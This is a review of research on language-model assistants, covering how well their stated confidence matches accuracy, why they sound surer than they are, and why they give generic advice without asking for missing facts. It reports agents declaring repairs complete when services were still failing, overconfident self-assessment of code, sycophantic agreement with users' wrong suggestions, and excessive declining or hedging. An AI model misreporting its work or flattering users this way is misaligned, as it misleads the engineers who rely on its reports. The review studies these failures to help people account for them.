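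Even the order of the phrases by accuracy changed from subject to subject. The average correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order in every subject and 0 would mean no relationship. So answers marked "probably" may be more accurate than answers marked "possibly" on medical questions but not on legal ones.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied the phrases that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use to express confidence. They compared each phrase with the model's consistency, not its accuracy, by repeating the same question several times and counting how many new answers did not contradict the first. When the phrases were ranked by consistency, most models kept roughly the same order from one task to another, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But for most models, much of that correlation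 came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. When they left out the unhedged answers, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An engineer can therefore learn more from whether an assistant hedges at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "likely".

### When a ranking is enough

An engineer with ten recommendations and time to check three needs the assistant's stated confidence only to rank them by how likely they are to be wrong, but deciding whether to skip a check requires an accurate probability. Suppose a wrong change would cause a two-hour outage and a five-minute check would catch it. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the chance of error is below 5/120, so the recommendation must be at least 95.8% likely to be right.

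In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence easily met that bar, but its measured accuracy did not. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had agents answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant to any given question. When GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was 90% or more, it averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% of those answers were right. If 98.4% had been right, skipping the check would cause about 2 minutes of outage on average. At 81.4%, it would cause about 22 minutes, over four times as long as the check takes. The real gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller, because an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 did better on the same test. When its stated confidence was 90% or more, it averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% of those answers were right.

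Ranking answers by confidence can also fail when the answers come from different models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out a teenager's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 88% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 62%, but neither model's confidence was a useful guide to which of its own answers were right. Gemini's was slightly higher when it was wrong. An engineer who asks two assistants and follows the more confident one may just be following the one that usually gives higher numbers. A model's usual confidence can also change with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62% on this test and close to 98% on the financial documents.

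### Coding and operations

Coding tasks resemble engineering advice more closely than quizzes do, because the work takes many steps and a plausible result can still fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks that required, on average, changing 107 lines across four files. Another agent running the same model inspected the code, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% but succeeded 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded 27% of the time.

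The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before any code existed ranked them slightly better, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the model's confidence. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work began because it could not confirm the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent gave an 82% chance after reading the finished code, but the code failed.

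Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. But with GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad code almost equally, so the agent's stated confidence became more realistic but no more useful for telling good code from bad.

*EET* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to stop early and save money, reports more encouraging results. Code changes that a model scored above 90 out of 100 passed their tests between 63.6% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Those scored below 40 passed only 8.7% to 13.8% of the time. *EET* describes the scores as reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, given that the pass rate in the top band was as low as 63.6%, but the scores are clearly useful for ranking changes. The two studies used different tasks, models and instructions, so it isn't clear why the scores ranked results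 well in one and barely at all in the other. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) examines other measures of uncertainty in models that work with code, and also concludes that a measure can be useful for ranking but unsafe to treat as a probability. It finds no measure reliable across all the tasks and models it covers.

There is little research on stated confidence in operations. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes systems. Their prototype asked the model for its confidence, but the number was poorly calibrated and varied between runs of the same incident. They replaced it with a confidence label set by a fixed rule, based on the share of data requests that succeeded and how many kinds of background material, such as records of similar incidents, the assistant found.

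The confidence label is consistent, but it reflects the evidence available to the assistant, not the quality of its advice. In ten staged incidents, the assistant named the right root cause every time, but reviewers judged its recommended fixes unusable in two of them. One set of fixes was too vague, and the other included a command for the wrong image registry. The rule gives both incidents the highest label, "Very High", because every data request had succeeded and all three kinds of background material were available.

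An agent also expresses confidence when it reports that a repair is finished, even if it gives no number. In the live-repair test by Fu and colleagues, agents declared the work complete in 2,675 of 3,000 trials, but only about four in ten of those declarations were right. In 756 of the failed trials, the service was still outside its normal limits when the agent declared the work complete. An engineer could have caught those cases by checking the service's error rate and response times.

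### From short answers to engineering advice

Quiz results apply only loosely to engineering advice, partly because the advice has no answer key. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show how much the marking matters. Using 141 open-ended answers, they chose a way to adjust the models' confidence, counting an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference. The adjustment improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact matching but worsened it by 0.103 when people marked the answers. Exact matching had rejected 42% of the correct answers.

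Engineering problems also often have several good solutions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that, on questions of the form "name one X that satisfies Y", models were right more often as the number of correct answers grew, but their estimated confidence fell. An assistant choosing among three sound fixes might therefore be underconfident. A method from *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) asks a model the same question many times, groups answers with the same meaning, and uses the size of a group as the confidence. It beat stated confidence on three sets of open-ended questions, but it could also be underconfident when a fault has three good fixes, because the answers can disagree without any of them being wrong.

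Most tests of stated confidence use a single question, but an engineer may argue with the assistant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, followed each answer with a message urging the model to change it. Across three small open models and three sets of questions, the calibration error of stated confidence rose in eight of the nine combinations, in one case from 22 to 42 percentage points. Larger models may resist pressure better, but the result is a reason not to treat confidence stated after an argument as new evidence.

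Unlike a quiz answer, a recommendation usually combines several claims. Suppose an assistant writes that the image cache is leaking memory, that switching it off will restore the service, and that it is 90% sure. If the diagnosis is right 90% of the time, and the fix works in 70% of those cases and no others, the recommendation succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. The assistant's stated confidence would be calibrated for the diagnosis but 27 percentage points too high for the recommendation.

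## Why do assistants sound sure when they are not?

Much of the overconfidence comes from training. Developers grade models in ways that reward a guess over "I don't know" and train them on preferences that favour assured wording. Other causes arise during a conversation. An assistant overrates answers it has already given, may go along with a diagnosis in the user's question, and often sounds equally sure whether its sources are good or bad. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and most of it comes from quiz and mathematics questions.

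### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam without negative marking, where a student should never leave a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing gives a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

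Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner chooses the threshold t. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2 points and should decline.

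Engineering penalties can be much higher. In the earlier example of a five-minute check and a two-hour outage, the 95.8% threshold for skipping the check corresponds to a penalty of 23 points.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which grades a coding agent's change only on whether it passes the tests, so an agent earns nothing for reporting that it lacks a fact it needs.

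OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about this research, shows how the scoring can favour the less careful model. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the scoring rules to the post's figures.

| Result per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
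| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Training can create the same incentive directly, because developers often reward reasoning models only for correct final answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats this as a special case of a general reward in which a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer receives a penalty chosen to suit the field. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would make answering worthwhile only above 50% and 99% confidence respectively.

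The derivation proves that an incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much overconfidence the incentive causes. Developers can also resist the incentive, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. And the incentive explains why an assistant answers instead of declining better than it explains why the assistant writes "definitely", because a grader that looks only at the final answer gives "probably the cache" and "definitely the cache" the same point.

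A more pessimistic explanation is that errors are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". Both claims can be true, because the proof counts any departure from the true answer as a failure, which seems to include "I don't know". Even a model that must sometimes be wrong could express low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

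### Training that favours assured answers

Preference training could explain this confident tone. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores answers higher when they sound sure, the assistant learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

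*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. Each answer was copied, with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 added to one copy and a score from 0 to 3 added to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for answers rejected in the original comparison. The paper also compared two small assistants with versions of the same models from before preference training. The earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

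Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with pairs such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five favoured an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

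Fein and colleagues did not examine whether assistants pick up these biases in training. The before-and-after comparison by Leng and colleagues suggests that they do. However, those assistants had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so leading assistants may differ.

Broader comparisons also point to the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this later training. It first measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to each option in a multiple-choice test. The later versions, used in the normal chat format, were more accurate, but their average calibration error was 15.8 percentage points higher. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that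 of the other steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Some of the overconfidence was present before the later training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the early versions and 61 for the later ones. Both figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong. The early versions may have become overconfident by imitating how people express certainty in the training text.

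### Inflated confidence in its own answers

An assistant's confidence in an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer either as the model's own reply or as the user's, and changed nothing else of substance. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own, and 27 points higher when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

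According to the researchers, a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, as if it would have answered differently had it been unsure. This reasoning fails in their experiment because they placed each of four options in the model's reply in turn, including options it would not have chosen. Only one option can be correct, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

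An engineer can use this result by pasting a recommendation into a new conversation as their own proposal and asking how likely it is to work. In the main test, presenting answers as the user's own reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by 18 points on average. But the totals above 100% show that considerable overconfidence remained, and the tests covered only questions with known answers. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, even a separate agent judging the finished code greatly overestimated the chance that it worked.

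This bias affects the confidence an assistant reports when asked how sure it is. It is a weaker explanation for the assured tone of a first reply, when the assistant does not yet have an answer of its own to defend.

### Questions that contain the diagnosis

Suppose an engineer writes, "The image cache is leaking again. How do I switch it off safely?" An assistant that answers directly will give the steps without checking whether the cache is leaking. The engineer may then read the confident steps as confirmation of the diagnosis, though the assistant only repeated it.

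Preference training may make assistants more likely to sound sure when they are not, since human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. Fein and colleagues found a similar tendency in reward models. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly, the five models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

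It is hard to train assistants out of agreeing with users, because users are often right. An engineer who suggests a cause may know the system well. One of the reward models favoured the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal calculations. When they used the same method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions, it had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

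The evidence on framing is indirect because it comes from reward models, not from assistants answering engineers. It also seems to conflict with the finding that models have less confidence in a user's answer than in their own. But the two effects could occur in sequence. The user's suggestion may influence the assistant's answer, and the assistant may then be as confident in that answer as if it had come up with it alone. No experiment described here tests this, but an engineer can avoid the risk by describing the symptoms and leaving out the suspected cause.

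### Missing and outdated sources

A model's prose stays fluent even when the model lacks the facts. It can learn the patterns of grammar and spelling from any text, but it can learn a person's birthday only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The connection limit on a company's database is a similar kind of fact.

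*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 89% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Current assistants may do better.

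Ulmer and colleagues also examined how five commercial models used words that strengthen or weaken a claim. The models' use of these words varied greatly with the subject and the conversation. In some cases their wording matched the accuracy of their answers perfectly, and in others they sounded surer when they were wrong.

Searching for sources helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing convincing. An outdated source causes a different problem, because the search appears to succeed. In Amazon's wiki incident, the AI tool inferred its advice from an outdated page, so there was no obvious gap to report.

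### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can change which answers the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues retrained one to give higher scores for high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train an assistant. On a set of school mathematics problems, the assistant's calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

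Another approach, a reward called RLCR, directly rewards accurate confidence. It gives one point for a right answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), as in the Brier score. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.04 at 20%, so the model should learn to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

In practice, the model may learn only to lower its confidence overall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small reasoning model this way. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

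The cause was a lack of low-confidence answers to learn from. This kind of training reinforces the better responses among those a model produces, and the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The researchers therefore added an earlier training stage using examples with a wide range of confidence levels. The model attempted each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt was the average of the share of the 50 attempts that were right and that attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the right ones got a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%.

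This extra stage improved calibration and the ranking of answers across 16 benchmarks for all five training methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar. The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the largest assistants.

### Tests that credit "I don't know"

Better training methods will spread slowly if they lower a model's position on leaderboards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also reduced its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the more careful version lower.

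One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, even without the two-answer remedy. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. An engineer who tells an assistant how serious a mistake would be can therefore expect some extra caution, but probably not enough.

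OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, under its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that might be wrong. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, called the company's ranking of outcomes "vague". The ranking puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how confident a model should be before it answers.

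### The cost of too much caution

An assistant that declines too often withholds good advice. The two-answer remedy reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by 30. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reductions were 10 and 19. For all four models, the remedy was worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer was more than about half the benefit of a right one. Wrong answers do that much harm in most changes to a live system, but perhaps not in a list of possible causes that an engineer can rule out in seconds.

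Hedging does similar harm if the hedges fall on right answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI partner decided turn by turn whether to accept its contribution. When the experimenters added hedges to exactly the turns they knew were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right turns barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were right. Acceptance then fell by about 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on right turns overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that these hedges helped people tell right contributions from wrong ones.

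When an assistant lacks a fact the decision depends on, such as the database's limit in the connection-pool example, it can ask for it instead of declining or hedging. However, a benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for asking.

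## Why do different situations get the same advice?

Assistants often give different engineers the same advice because the engineers' questions leave out the facts that set their situations apart. The assistant then recommends the most common solution instead of asking for those facts. Sometimes it recommends the common solution even when the question includes the deciding fact. Missing facts are the better documented cause and the easier one to fix, since recent coding agents often change their choice once they can see the project.

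### How the commonest answer wins

Suppose 100 teams ask which database to use for a new service, and none of them mentions anything unusual. PostgreSQL would be best for 70 of them, and another database would be best for the other 30. An assistant that recommends PostgreSQL to everyone is right 70% of the time. If it instead recommended PostgreSQL to a random 70% of the teams and the other database to the rest, it would be right only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Giving everyone the most common answer is therefore the best guess when the assistant can't tell the teams apart. That still gives 30 teams the wrong recommendation, and the assistant would need more facts about the teams to reduce that number.

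A language model learns roughly how often each option is recommended in its training text, which may differ from how often that option works best. Preference training can then narrow the range of answers. Its standard form rewards answers that a reward model scores highly and penalises the assistant for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their reward-model scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to recommend PostgreSQL 70% of the time and d is twice β, the odds of that recommendation rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, or 95%. In theory, a mild preference among raters for the familiar option can therefore make a common recommendation nearly universal, but how much of the sameness in real assistants comes from this step is unknown.

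### Strategic advice that follows fashion

The best-known study of generic advice comes from business strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models seven choices between opposed business strategies. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

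The models mostly gave very different companies the same advice: differentiate their products rather than sell cheap standard ones, use technology to help workers rather than replace them, and plan for the long term rather than the short term. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change these preferences, and more detailed information about the company had limited effect. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop" and attribute it to training text in which words like "augmentation" have good associations and "commoditization" has bad ones. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing, and the researchers warn that such hybrid strategies lack focus.

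The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were using the details of each case. This expectation is reasonable as long as the less fashionable option was clearly better for some of the companies. For example, a firm with two months of cash left should favour the short term, and a road salt producer can do little to differentiate its product. Uniform choices show that context had little influence. Showing that the advice was also bad would require cases with an agreed right answer, which are rare in strategy.

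Other research on management questions has mixed results. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar preference for fashionable options, with models repeatedly ranking AI first when asked for recommendations in several fields. But in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), describing a company's culture substantially changed the models' answers about ethics and green supply chains. Some of the changes contradicted research on real companies, so adapting an answer to context doesn't necessarily improve it.

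### Default languages and libraries

Software offers clearer cases, because some tools are unsuited to some jobs. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing the initial code for five projects. Python is a poor choice for all five because they need speed or close control of memory. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. For a trading platform that must react with minimal delay, seven of the eight models used Python most often. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose Java or C++.

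Twist and colleagues also asked the same models to list the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models generally didn't rank Python highly, and sometimes left it off the list, but most then wrote Python. So the default did not come from an inability to name alternatives. An engineer who wants the requirements to influence the choice should ask for the language first and the code afterwards.

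The same models each used only 32 to 39 libraries (packages of ready-made code) across 525 Python tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. This may overstate the fault, since the prompt told models to use an external library and a task can have several good solutions. Twist and colleagues also fault the models for choosing Flask for web servers far more often than FastAPI, whose popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub was growing faster. But popularity measures attention, and a team can have good reasons to choose the older library.

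A default is harder to defend when it overrides a decision the user has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models editing a user's code sometimes replaced the paid service the code used, even though the code already showed which service the user had chosen. Across seven models, 14.9% of these replacements were Google services and 2.1% were Amazon services.

All of these models are now old, and most of the tests gave them a short description without a project to inspect.

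### Agents that can see the project

Newer coding agents read the project's files before choosing tools. In February 2026, Ong and Vikati gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests such as "how do i deploy this?", none of which named a tool (*What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, 2026). Their firm, Amplifying, sells similar tests to software vendors. The agent chose GitHub Actions in 94% of its picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe in 91% for payments. But its choice of hosting company varied by project. It recommended Vercel every time for two JavaScript projects and Railway in 82% of cases for the Python one.

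Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with Claude Fable 5. In 13 of 20 categories, the most common choice depended on the type of project. For caching, which means keeping copies of data in fast memory, the agent wrote its own small cache in 16 of 28 picks. All 16 came with a note naming Redis, a separate cache server, as the replacement. In one case, the agent explained that its own cache suited a program running as a single process, and that Redis could replace it once there were several processes.

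A default is much more useful when it comes with a note on when to abandon it. The service in the connection-pool example runs as four instances, and their private caches could hold four different versions of the same record, so an engineer who read the note would see that the default doesn't apply. However, the note doesn't prove that the agent would have chosen Redis if it had known about the four instances.

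In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) picked six coding choices where both options work, such as whether a web service returns an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, four agents all had the same default for each choice. The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the opposite option and told the agents to follow existing conventions, which they did in 359 of 360 trials.

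The location of the examples strongly affected which option the agents chose. When three files for the same part of the service used one option and three files for a neighbouring part used the other, the agents nearly always copied the nearer files. A written rule could override the existing code. When all the existing code used the other option, agents adopted the desired one and produced working code in none of 60 trials without guidance, 38 of 60 with a code example, and 59 of 60 with a rule stating that the desired option took priority.

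This is strong evidence that current agents can abandon a default. It doesn't show that they can tell when they should, because both options worked equally well and the agents had instructions to follow the project. Existing code also seldom records the reasons behind it, so an agent may copy a decision long after the reason for it stopped applying. Amazon's outdated wiki led to bad advice in a similar way.

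### Similar answers from different models

Asking a second assistant may not help an engineer who suspects a generic answer, because different models often have the same defaults. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories. In 6 of those 7, that choice was to write custom code instead of using an existing tool.

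Agreement between advisers is less informative when they share the same defaults. Suppose two advisers choose between two options and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right when they agree is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If they always give the same answer, the probability stays at 80%.

Researchers disagree about how alike models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%.

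The more important objection from Schaeffer and colleagues is to the original paper's baseline. The paper scored how similar two answers were and counted scores above 0.8 as convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which naturally score near zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas but addressed the same question, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some remains unexplained, since the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. Neither paper has a matching set of human answers, so we can't tell from this work whether models are more alike than people are.

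Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Romasanta and colleagues suggest using models to generate alternatives. An engineer who asks for three different designs, and the conditions that suit each one best, may get an uncommon option that wouldn't appear in response to a request for a single recommendation.

### Answering instead of asking

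An assistant could often find out which situation it is dealing with by asking. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real questions to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. Larger models were not clearly better. The paper attributes the lack of questions to training that consists mostly of single exchanges and rewards direct answers.

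An assistant may give generic advice because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it doesn't ask even when it can recognise the gap. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on factual questions with several possible meanings. Most of the models recognised the ambiguous questions 60% to 80% of the time when asked whether they were ambiguous. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so these rates somewhat overstate their ability to tell the two apart. When the models were asked to answer the same ambiguous questions, even those most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given relevant documents. If the same holds in engineering, attaching a log file could make an assistant less likely to ask about a fact that the log doesn't contain.

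In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code asked clarifying questions instead of choosing a tool in 136 of 2,430 cases, or about 6%. It did this most often for feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, and for background jobs, where it might ask how much work to expect. Asking is sensible there because the best tool depends heavily on scale.

Asking the user questions improves the result when the user can answer them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models vague requests for games, small apps and websites, and let them question simulated users. Clarification consistently improved the requirements the models wrote, and it also improved the code that followed. But the models that were best at asking did not necessarily write the best requirements, because they also had to combine the answers correctly.

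Too many questions waste the time the engineer hoped to save. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn a written brief into settings for software that finds the best shape for a mechanical part. Allowing questions corrected all six of the main agent's remaining misreadings, but it also produced 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting the agent to questions about items it had marked as assumptions eliminated those 45 but also lost three correct results, because the agent often didn't ask about its own assumptions.

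Training can help a model judge when to ask for more information. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples, rewarding each question for the information it obtained and its effect on the final answer. The model then asked for the missing information in over 88% of vague requests without asking too many questions about complete ones.

### Which missing facts matter

A good question concerns a fact that would change the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this exactly for 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. They give each plan a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that can't be carried out. The value of a missing fact is

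Δ = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Δ is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't ask. If the same plan is best whatever the answer is, Δ is zero and asking can't improve the decision. In one task, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, and Δ is 0.353 for an agent that knows only the written records. Vehicle 2 also has an earlier deadline, but the same plan is best with or without it, so Δ is zero.

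A fact can affect the outcome without affecting which decision is best. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about the price has no value once the other facts are known.

Four models attempted every task twice, once with all the facts and once with some facts available only by asking a simulated colleague. The table gives the average loss of each model's first plan.

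| Model | Loss when told every fact | Loss when it had to ask | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

The models could mostly solve the problems but didn't find out what the problems were. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the deciding facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than similar facts that made no difference. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

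Asking is harder in the test than it usually is at work. The simulated colleague answers only questions about specific objects, so "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A real colleague might mention the early deadline at once, but might also not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software requests, therefore considers both whether users can answer a question and how much the missing information affects success.

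### When the common answer is right

Common advice has advantages. Twist and colleagues note that popular languages and libraries tend to produce readable, reliable code that works in many environments. A team that chooses a common database can also find documentation, known fixes for its faults and people who have run it. An unusual database that is slightly faster may cause more trouble than its speed is worth when the team's only expert in it leaves.

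When a model usually picks the same tool, that isn't evidence of a fault. Claude Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions in all 55 of its picks for automated building and testing, and that may have been a good choice for all of those projects. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training text.

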